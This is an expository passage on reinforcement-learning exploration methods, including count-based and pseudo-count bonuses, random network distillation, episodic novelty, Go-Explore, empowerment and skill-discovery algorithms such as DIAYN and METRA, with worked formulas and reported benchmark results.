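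The square root comes from statistics. The likely error in an average of $n$ independent samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates for that action could still be. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, built an algorithm around it called MBIE-EB. The agent records the average reward $\hat{R}$ for each action in each state and how often each next state followed, $\hat{T}$. It then solves

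$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

and takes the action with the highest $\tilde{Q}$. Because the bonus is inside the equation, its value passes backwards like that of any other reward, and the agent will cross several familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. An action can come out on top because it is good or because the agent knows little about it. In the second case, trying it makes the estimate more accurate.

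Strehl and Littman proved that this works in any environment with finitely many states and actions. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best one is at most a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and a few other quantities. Algorithms with this property are called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct". The proof limits the number of these steps but not when they happen, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment for the first time.

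*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the limit, ignoring logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{|S|^2 |A|}{\epsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\epsilon$ is the shortfall we are willing to tolerate. Doubling the number of states multiplies this by four. In the combination lock, going from 20 positions to 40 multiplied the number of random attempts by about a million. But the limit is useless as a forecast of training time, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the last factor alone contributes $10^{12}$.

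### Counting when nothing repeats

Visit counts are only informative if states recur. In a video game, one moving enemy can make every screen image new. Almost every count is then zero, so a new room gets the same bonus as a familiar room with the enemy in a new place.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They start from a density model, which assigns a probability to any observation on the basis of the observations so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model assigns to an observation $x$ just before the agent sees it, and $\rho'$ the probability it assigns to $x$ just after learning from it. Now suppose the model worked by counting, and had seen $x$ on $\hat{N}$ occasions out of $\hat{n}$. Then

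$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}.$$

The first equation gives $\hat{n} = \hat{N}/\rho$. Substituting this into the second and solving for $\hat{N}$ gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

If the model's probabilities are empirical frequencies, the formula returns the true count. For example, if $x$ has occurred 3 times in 10 observations, then $\rho = 3/10$ and $\rho' = 4/11$. The numerator is $21/110$ and the denominator is $7/110$, so the pseudo-count is 3.

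The formula is useful because it also works for models that generalise. Suppose a model gives two images the same probability, 0.01. If seeing the first raises its probability to 0.02, its pseudo-count is about 1. If seeing the second raises its probability only to 0.0101, its pseudo-count is about 99, even if that exact image has never appeared. The model has already learned so much from similar images that seeing this one barely changes its probability.

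Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting and walking up the screen, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, although the cars were in different positions each time. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. This ranking was correct, since the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and their ratio was wrong too.

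The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N} + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for something entirely new and about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1. Bellemare and colleagues showed that the information an observation gives the density model is at most $1/\hat{N}$. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had proved in 2009 that bonuses limited to a constant times $1/n$ explore too little for a PAC-MDP guarantee. A reward for immediate information gain therefore can't have that guarantee, but the pseudo-count bonus, because of its square root, does have it in small environments where pseudo-counts equal real counts. Bellemare and colleagues expected that a similar result could be proved for games like *Freeway*, but they did not prove one.

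The method also requires that the density model never assign an observation a lower probability after training on it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to detect novelty without a density model. Their method, usually shortened to RND, uses two neural networks:

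1. The target network starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each observation into a list of numbers, which mean nothing in particular.
2. The predictor network trains on the observations the agent collects, and learns to output the same numbers as the target.
3. The bonus for an observation is the predictor's squared error on it, $\|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\|^2$.

Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent according to how badly a predictor network matches the output of a fixed, randomly initialized target network. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the predictor's error is larger in a new room than in a familiar one. Earlier methods rewarded errors in predicting the next observation, which can attract an agent to anything random. RND avoids this because the target's output depends only on the current observation,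 so the predictor always has a fixed output to learn.

In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, and the bonus would vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and a varying number of examples of a second digit, then measured its error on new examples of the second digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the predictor had not learned to copy the target on every input.

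Errors vary in size between games and during training, so the researchers divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. They also rescale the observations, because the frozen target can't adapt to its inputs and might otherwise produce nearly the same output for all of them.

RND is simpler than a pseudo-count and takes less computation, but its bonus has no exact relationship to the number of visits to a state. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks: the method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network, and the bonus disappears as the predictor adapts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which also allows an analysis of how the bonus shrinks. That analysis assumes the distributions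 for different states are independent, which may not hold when a neural network produces them.

### Results on *Montezuma's Revenge*

Both methods became known for their results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms. When Bellemare and colleagues published their paper, most agents scored close to zero. With the pseudo-count bonus, their agent learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames of training, and one run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

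RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. One run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500. Most of the experiments used nearly 2 billion frames, far more than Bellemare and colleagues used, so the comparison with the no-bonus agent is the best evidence for RND itself.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. Four of the five runs in the best setting reached a score of 6,700 at some point, because agents have to pick up keys, which earn points, to get to new rooms. They did not keep scoring at that level because picking up the same key again is no longer new.

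Once agents that received both rewards had collected all the points they knew how to get, they often spent their time near danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to survive, so the bonus for them stays high.

The agents also rarely finished the level, which requires long-term planning. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for reaching the last room was too small and too distant to make up for those points.

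Later methods have surpassed these scores. *Go-Explore* (2019), which uses a different approach described below, averaged 43,763 points without game-specific knowledge and 666,474 with some. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), beat the human world record of 1.2 million.

### Lifelong and episodic novelty

The bonuses described so far are lifelong, meaning they compare an observation with everything the agent has seen in training. An episodic bonus compares it only with what the agent has seen in the current episode, and resets at the start of the next one.

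Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two types of bonus in a game where an agent must get through several rooms with walls of lava. Touching a wall ends the episode, and only reaching the exit earns a reward. Both bonuses were based on counts of the agent's positions on the map. The researchers varied the number of maps, and each episode used one chosen at random.

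| Number of maps | Average reward, lifelong bonus | Average reward, episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

When an agent trains on many maps, it soon uses up its lifelong bonus for a location such as the top left corner, even though that corner contains something different on the next map. The episodic bonus avoids this problem but can fail on a single map. Suppose the map has ten corridors, only one of which leads to a reward, and each episode is just long enough to walk down one corridor. The agent gets the same episodic bonus for every corridor in every episode, so it has no reason to switch and settles on the right one with probability 1/10. With a lifelong bonus, the agent uses up the bonus in the first corridor and moves on to the next. In a fixed maze of this kind, agents earned an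 average reward of 0.96 with the lifelong bonus and 0.10 with the episodic bonus.

How well a lifelong bonus works depends on whether the things it counts have the same significance from one episode to the next. When Henaff and colleagues counted the lava game's text messages instead of positions, the lifelong bonus scored 0.99 even with unlimited maps, while the episodic bonus scored 0.59.

#### Never Give Up and Agent57

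*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses episodic novelty to keep an agent revisiting every part of its environment. The agent stores its recent observations in a memory and earns a bonus when the current one is far from the nearest stored ones. The method measures distance using features from a network that learns to predict which action led from one observation to the next. These features tend to capture what the agent can control and leave out the rest, such as passing clouds.

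In *Never Give Up* (2020), a single network learns a family of policies, from ones that mostly explore to ones that mostly pursue the score, so experience gathered by exploring also improves the score-seeking policies. The method doubled the performance of its base agent on the hard-exploration games in a standard set of 57 Atari games. *Agent57* (2020) added a mechanism for choosing among these policies during training and was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

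Agent57 needed a great deal of experience. A successor described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) scored about 862,000 on *Asterix* after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 763,000 after 90 billion. Agent57's extra training still helped on some games. In *Alien*, it scored 253,000, compared with the successor's 84,000 after a billion frames.

#### NovelD and E3B

NovelD combines lifelong and episodic novelty. As *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) explains, it rewards an agent for moving from a less novel state to a more novel one, and only on the first visit to that state in the episode:

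$$b = \max\big(w(s_{t+1}) - \alpha\, w(s_t),\ 0\big) \times \mathbb{1}[\text{first visit this episode}],$$

where $w$ is usually the RND error and $\alpha$ is a constant.

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found that NovelD and two similar methods failed to learn without the first-visit condition. The condition is also a weakness, because it relies on exact counts. In a set of tasks called MiniHack, each observation includes a clock, so every state is a first visit, and standard NovelD failed completely on the two tasks they examined. Counting the agent's position alone solved just one of them, and counting the game's messages alone solved just the other, so a designer would have to know in advance what to count.

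Their own method, E3B, replaces the count with a measure that also works for states that never repeat exactly. It describes each state with a list of features $\phi$, learned in the same way as those in Never Give Up, and calculates

$$b(s_t) = \phi(s_t)^{\top} C^{-1} \phi(s_t), \qquad C = \sum_{i<t} \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^{\top} + \lambda I,$$

where the sum covers the current episode and $\lambda I$ is a small term that makes the inverse exist. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the agent has seen nine states with features $(1, 0)$. Another such state earns a bonus of $1/10$, and a state with features $(0, 1)$ earns 1. If each state has a feature of its own and $\lambda$ is very small, a repeat visit earns almost exactly one divided by the number of earlier visits in the episode.

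*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) confirmed the difference by adding random noise to every observation in a set of grid mazes. NovelD failed completely, while E3B still worked reasonably well. A bonus based on how many steps separate two states did better than either.

Lifelong and episodic bonuses fail in different settings, so Henaff and colleagues (2023) multiplied them. A state then earns a large bonus only if it is new both within the current episode and across training. Multiplying the episodic bonus E3B by the lifelong bonus RND gave the best results published up to then on 16 MiniHack tasks.

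### When an agent has to remember what it found

An agent benefits from finding something new only if it can remember it. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested agents with the E3B bonus, the NovelD bonus or no bonus, using networks with five kinds of memory and one network without memory. The bonuses took only the current observation as input, so any difference between networks came from how they used the same signal.

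In the most demanding task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so a good agent tests squares and remembers the results. The table gives success rates for some of the networks under two task rewards. One is given only for reaching the goal, and the other also gives 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.

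| Network | Goal only: no bonus | E3B | NovelD | Progress: no bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (an older design) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| no memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When only the goal earned a reward, the two bonuses did about equally well, and the network's memory determined how much they helped. When progress earned a reward, E3B reduced the success of four of the five networks with memory, while NovelD did little harm and helped GatedDeltaNet considerably. The researchers think E3B interferes with the reward for progress because it gives some bonus at every step, while NovelD gives one only occasionally.

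Frequent reward alone did not make a bonus unnecessary. In another version, agents received tiny rewards for re-entering squares they already knew. Without a bonus, success fell to between 0.02 and 0.07 for the networks with memory. With the E3B bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did as well as when only reaching the goal was rewarded.

A small penalty for each step off the path was worse still. Without a bonus, every network ended with a success rate of zero, because the agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out. Either bonus brought the success rates of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to between 0.55 and 0.59. NovelD's bonus got the agents moving again even though it was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty.

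The pattern was different in a task where the agent must look at an object near the start and remember it until it reaches a fork. Without a bonus, three of the networks did no better than guessing, and E3B raised them to between 0.91 and 0.98. Remembering one object is easy for any of these networks, so the bonus only had to get the agent to look. In a third task, the environment gave the agent ten symbols to repeat in reverse, and neither bonus made a real difference because there was nothing to explore.

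All of these results come from small, simple environments and one learning algorithm, but they show that a ranking of bonuses from one task and one network may not carry over to another, even when both tasks have equally sparse rewards.

### Losing track of a frontier

A lifelong bonus runs out as the agent collects it, which can keep the agent from reaching places it hasn't explored. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the left one, then happens to turn right in later episodes and explores all of the right one. The far half of the left maze would still earn a full bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the way there. Its network may also have forgotten the route while learning about the right maze.

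Strehl and Littman's agent would not have this trouble, because it keeps a complete table of the environment and recalculates the value of distant bonuses as it learns. Neural networks trained on recent experience have no such table. An episodic bonus helps by restoring the reward along the route each episode, but the agent still has to find its way back while trying random actions, any of which may kill it.

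*Go-Explore* deals with this by storing the places that the agent has reached. It groups similar screens together, and for each group it keeps a way of getting back. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a stored state, with a preference for those it has seldom visited.
2. Return to that state without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, and store any new states along with the routes to them.

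In a simulator, the agent can return to an earlier state by loading a saved game. The resulting routes may fail if the game behaves slightly differently, so a second phase trains a policy to imitate them.

Saved games are a considerable advantage that the RND agents lacked, so the scores of the two methods are not directly comparable. *First return, then explore* also includes a version that learns a policy for travelling back and so does not need saved games. In both versions, novelty mainly determines where the agent starts exploring. Go-Explore's success is therefore better evidence for remembering frontiers than for adding a novelty bonus to the reward.

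Because losing a life doesn't lower the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the version with a learned policy also sacrificed lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. It often reached the final treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the simulator then kept it from going on to the next level. Ending each episode at the first death solved the problem.

### Measuring novelty exactly in software

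Pseudo-counts, RND and E3B all estimate how new something is. An agent that operates software can use an exact measure instead, because the software can record which parts of its code have run.

Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, used this to train a language-model agent called JAMEL to explore web applications. After each click or other action, they add up the lines, branches, statements and functions that have run at least once so far:

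$$C(t) = \text{lines} + \text{branches} + \text{statements} + \text{functions}.$$

The agent receives a reward of 1 if the total has gone up and 0 if it hasn't. Code that has run once never counts as new again, even after the browser goes back to the start page, so the agent can't collect rewards by repeating the same actions. Easy rewards run out first, and later ones require longer sequences of actions.

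The agent compresses each past step into a single vector and has to use these vectors to tell what it has already tried. To collect training data, Tian and colleagues had a general-purpose language model explore 86 applications. They cut each episode off after its last rewarded step and discarded episodes without any reward. JAMEL then learned to imitate the remaining 24,000 steps. The researchers thus used the novelty reward to select training examples. They did not train the agent on this reward with reinforcement learning, which they leave for future work.

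JAMEL reached new code on an average of 20.7 out of 50 steps in 10 applications that were not in its training data. Two open models built for operating software averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given its full history, averaged 19.9 with text alone and 20.9 with screenshots, but it processed about 18 and 22 times as much input as JAMEL, respectively. Tian and colleagues did not test a model trained on unselected steps, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the novelty reward and how much from imitating a capable explorer.

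Even an exact measure of which code has run can miss differences in novelty. A step that runs one new line gets the same reward as one that opens a whole new part of the application, and a search for a different product may get none because it runs the same code as the last search.

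## Rewards for control and for learning skills

A novelty reward runs out once the agent has reached something new, even if the agent couldn't reach it again. To train an agent that can produce chosen results on demand, researchers reward it for control or skill instead.

### Skills in the playroom

In their 2004 playroom experiment, Singh and colleagues combined an intrinsic reward with options, which are reusable skills that work much like subroutines in a computer program. An option has three parts:

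- an initiation set, which lists the states where the agent can start the option
- a policy, which chooses actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

An option is more flexible than a fixed sequence of actions because its policy responds to the state at every step. The policy can also call other options, so a skill for turning on music can use a skill for turning on the light. For each option, the agent learns an option model that predicts where the option will end from a given starting state.

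The playroom is a small grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks and a toy monkey. The agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker, and can operate an object only when its eye and hand are both on it. Pressing the blue block turns music on and pressing the red one turns it off, but both look grey in the dark. A kicked ball rolls to the marker, and the bell rings if the ball hits it. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing. Making it cry out takes 14 actions, because the agent has to turn on the light to find the blue block, start the music, turn the light off again, put the marker on the bell and kick the ball.

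The researchers specified in advance that changes in light and sound are salient, meaning worth noticing. The first time a salient event happens, the agent creates an option for bringing it about. Whenever event $e$ happens, the agent receives an intrinsic reward of

$$r = \tau\left[1 - P_e(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $P_e$ is the probability that the option model gave to this outcome and $\tau$ is a constant. This has the same form as the simplest knowledge-based reward, but applies only to salient events.

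The intrinsic reward affects only the value function that controls the agent's overall behaviour, so it determines what the agent practises. Each option learns how to reach its own event from a separate reward for doing so.

The agent learned the easy skills first. It turned the light on and off many times until its model predicted the result well, then moved on to harder events as the reward for the light shrank. It still used the light switch afterwards, because the music and the monkey both depend on it. Once it had the simpler skills, it learned the complex ones fairly quickly.

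Singh and colleagues then gave a task reward each time the monkey cried out. Over 100 runs, an agent that also received intrinsic rewards learned the task much more easily, on average, than one that received only the task reward.

#### Separating the skills from the reward

The better agent in that comparison had both options and intrinsic reward, while the other had neither. Barto and Şimşek separated the effects of the two by testing three agents in the same playroom. One used only basic actions, another learned options without intrinsic reward, and the third learned options and received intrinsic reward. The options helped greatly, but adding intrinsic reward did not improve performance, and weighting it heavily slowed learning.

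They found two causes. The agent continued to assign a high value to some actions long after their intrinsic reward had disappeared. The reward's influence also spread poorly from the salient event to the earlier actions that led to it.

Barto and Şimşek argued that a single task is a poor test of intrinsic reward, which is meant to build skills for many later tasks. Barto and colleagues had also pointed out that some useless skills are acceptable, because the agent can learn to ignore them once it has a task. These arguments are reasonable, but neither paper tested them on a range of tasks.

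#### A simulated robot

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: A Promising Framework for Developmental Robot Learning* (Stout, Konidaris and Barto, 2005) tested nearly the same algorithm on a simulated robot in two rooms. The robot started in the dark. It had to push one panel to turn on the light and another to open the door before it could reach a charger, which gave a task reward. It reliably turned on the light after about 2,500 steps, and discovered how to open the door and charge itself after about 12,500. It also learned not to turn the light off or close the door.

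The researchers noted that rewarding failed predictions can mislead an agent in places like the Dark Room, where it can't learn to predict what happens. The usual remedy is to reward improvement in predictions instead. They also noted that the algorithm was poorly suited to learning directly from a real robot's many continuous sensor readings. The simulated robot didn't have this problem because it was given its location and ready-made actions such as approaching an object.

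### Empowerment

The playroom agent's designers had to specify which events mattered. Empowerment avoids this by measuring how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the motivation with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because they want to be prepared.

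Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ the observation that follows it. The empowerment of state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over every way the agent might choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does.

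If every action has one certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. Take a grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and observes its own position:

| Starting cell | Actions | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the open | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| in a corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| in the open | 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
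| in a corner | 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits |

An agent in the open can choose among 25 sequences of two actions but can reach only 13 cells, because some sequences end in the same place. Five, for instance, lead back to the start. An agent that picked all 25 equally often would get only 3.54 bits. To get 3.70 bits, it has to choose its sequences so that it ends in each cell equally often.

Randomness in the effects of an agent's actions reduces its empowerment. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. If the buttons always work, its empowerment is 1 bit. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, its empowerment is 0.53 bits, and if the lamps light at random, it is zero. It is also zero if the agent can't see the lamps, because empowerment measures only the control that an agent can perceive.

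An agent that receives empowerment as a reward moves to states that leave many results within reach. It stays out of dead ends and avoids getting stuck. But Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment is not designed to make agents explore. It picks out good states once the agent knows how its actions work nearby, so an agent that is already in a highly empowered state has no reason to look further. It also gives no help with a goal that lies in a state with low empowerment. If the battery charger is in a corner, the agent will tend to stay away from it. (Researchers can also compute empowerment for someone else, such as a person the agent is helping.)

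### Estimating empowerment

The standard method for calculating empowerment exactly, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, goes through all the action sequences and resulting states. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of length 5 and about 9.8 million of length 10. The number of states can be much larger when they are images, since even a 20 × 20-pixel black-and-white image has $2^{400}$ possible values. The algorithm also requires the probability of each resulting state after each action sequence, which the agent usually doesn't know.

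Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with an estimate from a neural network called a decoder. The decoder receives the states before and after a sequence of actions, and learns to guess what the actions were. Its guesses, $q(a \mid s, s')$, give a lower bound:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(A \mid s, s')\right].$$

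If every sequence leads somewhere different, a good decoder can always identify which one the agent took. The last term is then zero, and the bound equals the entropy of the actions. The bound falls when many sequences lead to the same place, because the decoder can't reliably identify which one was taken. The method alternates between improving the decoder and shifting the agent's choices towards sequences that the decoder can identify.

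The bound is exact if the decoder's probabilities are right and too low otherwise. A state can therefore appear to have little empowerment because the decoder has not learned enough about it.

Mohamed and Rezende first checked their estimates in rooms with at most 400 positions, where they could also compute the exact values. The estimates came from images, but they peaked in the same places as the exact values, such as the centre of a large room and the area near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room test, the estimated and exact values had a correlation of 1.00.

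Later experiments used scenes too complex for the exact method. In a scene with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall to protect itself, and in another scene it learned to escape from a predator. The agent had no task reward in any of these scenes. But they are favourable cases for empowerment, because the same behaviour keeps the agent alive and keeps its options open.

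*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a different approximation for continuous movement. It treats the effect of the actions on the future state as linear and adds random noise to the agent's sensor. A standard formula from communications engineering then gives the empowerment without a decoder. The noise is necessary because an agent with perfectly precise sensors could distinguish infinitely many results. The designer can also choose which parts of the state the sensor detects, which determines the kinds of control that count toward empowerment.

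### Learning skills that a classifier can tell apart

Empowerment tells an agent where to be, but it doesn't leave the agent with a set of named skills. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, adapted the same mathematics to produce one. Their method, DIAYN, repeats four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, pick a skill label $z$ at random from a fixed list.
2. Act for the whole episode with a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ that takes the label as an input.
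3. Train a classifier $q(z \mid s)$ to guess the label from each state the agent visits.
4. Reward the agent at each step with $r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of picking that label.

With 20 skills and natural logarithms, the reward is 0 when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.05 (chance), 2.30 when the probability is 0.5, and 3.00 when it is 1. Training is cooperative, since the agent and the classifier both score higher when different skills lead to different states.

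The term $-\log p(z)$ is the same for every skill, but without it the reward could never be positive, and the agent would do best by ending each episode as soon as possible.

The full objective adds a preference for varied actions:

$$I(S;Z) + H[A \mid S, Z] = H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] + H[A \mid S, Z].$$

The entropy of the skill label, $H[Z]$, is as large as possible because all labels are equally likely. Lowering $H[Z \mid S]$ makes the label easy to recover from the state. Raising $H[A \mid S, Z]$ makes each skill act as randomly as it can. A skill that acts randomly and is still recognisable has to stay well away from the states other skills visit, or its random actions would sometimes take it into them.

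The term $I(S;Z)$ corresponds to the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills, except that the probabilities of the skills stay fixed. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also learned these probabilities. It picked the most distinctive skills more and more often, stopped training the others, and soon used only a handful. Fixing the probabilities prevents this.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on simulated bodies without task reward. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, though never in a straight line. In several benchmark environments, one of the learned skills solved the standard task.

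### Making skills cover more ground

Skills can be almost identical and still be easy to tell apart. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this and relied on the random actions to push skills further apart. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue that methods of this kind still tend to learn simple, static behaviour, because mutual information does not measure distance. For example, a robot that stands still in 20 slightly different poses earns the maximum reward of 3.00 per step if the classifier can recognise each pose, and it could earn no more by running in 20 directions.

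METRA measures how far apart states are by temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. It learns a function $\phi$ that converts each state into a short list of numbers, and uses the reward

$$r = \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^{\top} z, \qquad \text{with } \|\phi(s) - \phi(s')\| \le 1 \text{ for neighbouring states.}$$

Here the skill $z$ is a direction, and the agent earns reward for moving in that direction in the space of $\phi$. If $z$ has length 1, the total reward for an episode can't exceed the temporal distance between its first and last states, because $\phi$ can change by at most 1 per step. A robot that only shifts into a pose five steps away can earn at most 5, however long the episode lasts, while one that runs somewhere 200 steps away could earn up to 200. Because $\phi$ and the policy train together, $\phi$ comes to represent the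 ways of moving that lead furthest.

Temporal distance also works for images. Earlier methods that measured ordinary distance between observations failed on camera images, because two images only one step apart may differ in many pixels.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned to make a four-legged robot and a humanoid travel in varied directions using camera images as input. Rewards for pure exploration, including RND, mostly produced chaotic movement. A body with many joints has almost endless combinations of joint angles and positions, so an agent can keep finding new ones without going far.

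The environments suited METRA in some respects. The researchers coloured the floors so that the agent could work out its location from the image. Most movements were also about as easy to reverse as to make. This helped because METRA treats the distance between two states as no longer than the shorter direction of travel, which could be too restrictive where one direction is much longer than the other.

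Skills that take an agent far are not always useful or safe. *COLLIE* (2026) surveys newer methods that steer skill learning with prior knowledge, for example by adding safety constraints or using human preferences to identify regions worth exploring. DIAYN allowed a simple version of this. If its classifier sees only the simulated ant's centre of mass, the agent has to learn skills that move its whole body, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that these skills worked better for a navigation task. Such guidance makes the skills more relevant but reduces the independence from particular tasks that motivated the approach.

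### Agents that choose their own goals

DIAYN and METRA pick the next skill to practise at random, which wastes time on skills that the agent has mastered or can't yet learn. An agent can instead record how well it does at each goal and practise where it is improving. Suppose a robot arm has these success rates:

| Goal | Earlier attempts | Recent attempts | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| grasp a nearby cup | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
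| grasp a distant cup | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| grasp a cup behind glass | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The arm goes to the distant cup when it chooses goals by progress. If it chose the goal with the lowest success rate instead, it would go to the cup behind glass, where practice is useless. When the designer counts falling success rates as well as rising ones, the arm will also return to a skill it has begun to lose.

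Barto and Şimşek tested a reward for this kind of progress after their prediction-error reward had failed to help. Their measure of competence, $P(s' \mid s, o)$, is the probability that option $o$ gets from state $s$ to its goal $s'$, discounted for the number of steps it takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a skill that always takes ten steps scores $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and one that takes five scores 0.59. The reward at each step was the total change in this score over all options and starting states:

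$$r_t = \sum_{o} \sum_{s' \in G_o} \sum_{s \in I_o} \big[P_t(s' \mid s, o) - P_{t-1}(s' \mid s, o)\big],$$

where $G_o$ is the set of goal states for option $o$ and $I_o$ is the set of states where it can start. Shortening that skill from ten steps to five would thus earn 0.24 for each starting state.

One experiment used a simplified playroom where the agent learned only one skill, turning on the music, and received a task reward for making the monkey cry out. The progress reward helped early in training but later distracted the agent from the task. Because the agent had only one skill to improve, the experiment shows how such a reward can interfere with a task, but not how well an agent chooses among many goals.

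Agents can also practise goals without measuring competence. LEXA explores where its model of the world is most uncertain and uses that experience to train a policy for reaching any given state. METRA can reach a given state without a separate policy. It computes the direction from $\phi$ of the current state to $\phi$ of the goal and runs the skill for that direction. In Park and colleagues' tests, METRA did best on all five goal-reaching tasks. LEXA did reasonably well on three but struggled with the ant and the humanoid, probably because a complete model of such complex bodies is hard to learn.

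### Whether the skills help with later tasks

In 2021, Laskin and colleagues introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to measure how much training without a task reward speeds up learning a later task. According to Park and colleagues, the leading methods on this and similar benchmarks in 2023 were pure exploration methods rather than methods that learn separate skills. In most of Park and colleagues' environments, agents trained with METRA reached more places than agents trained with these exploration methods, but that doesn't show that METRA would have prepared agents better for the benchmark's tasks.

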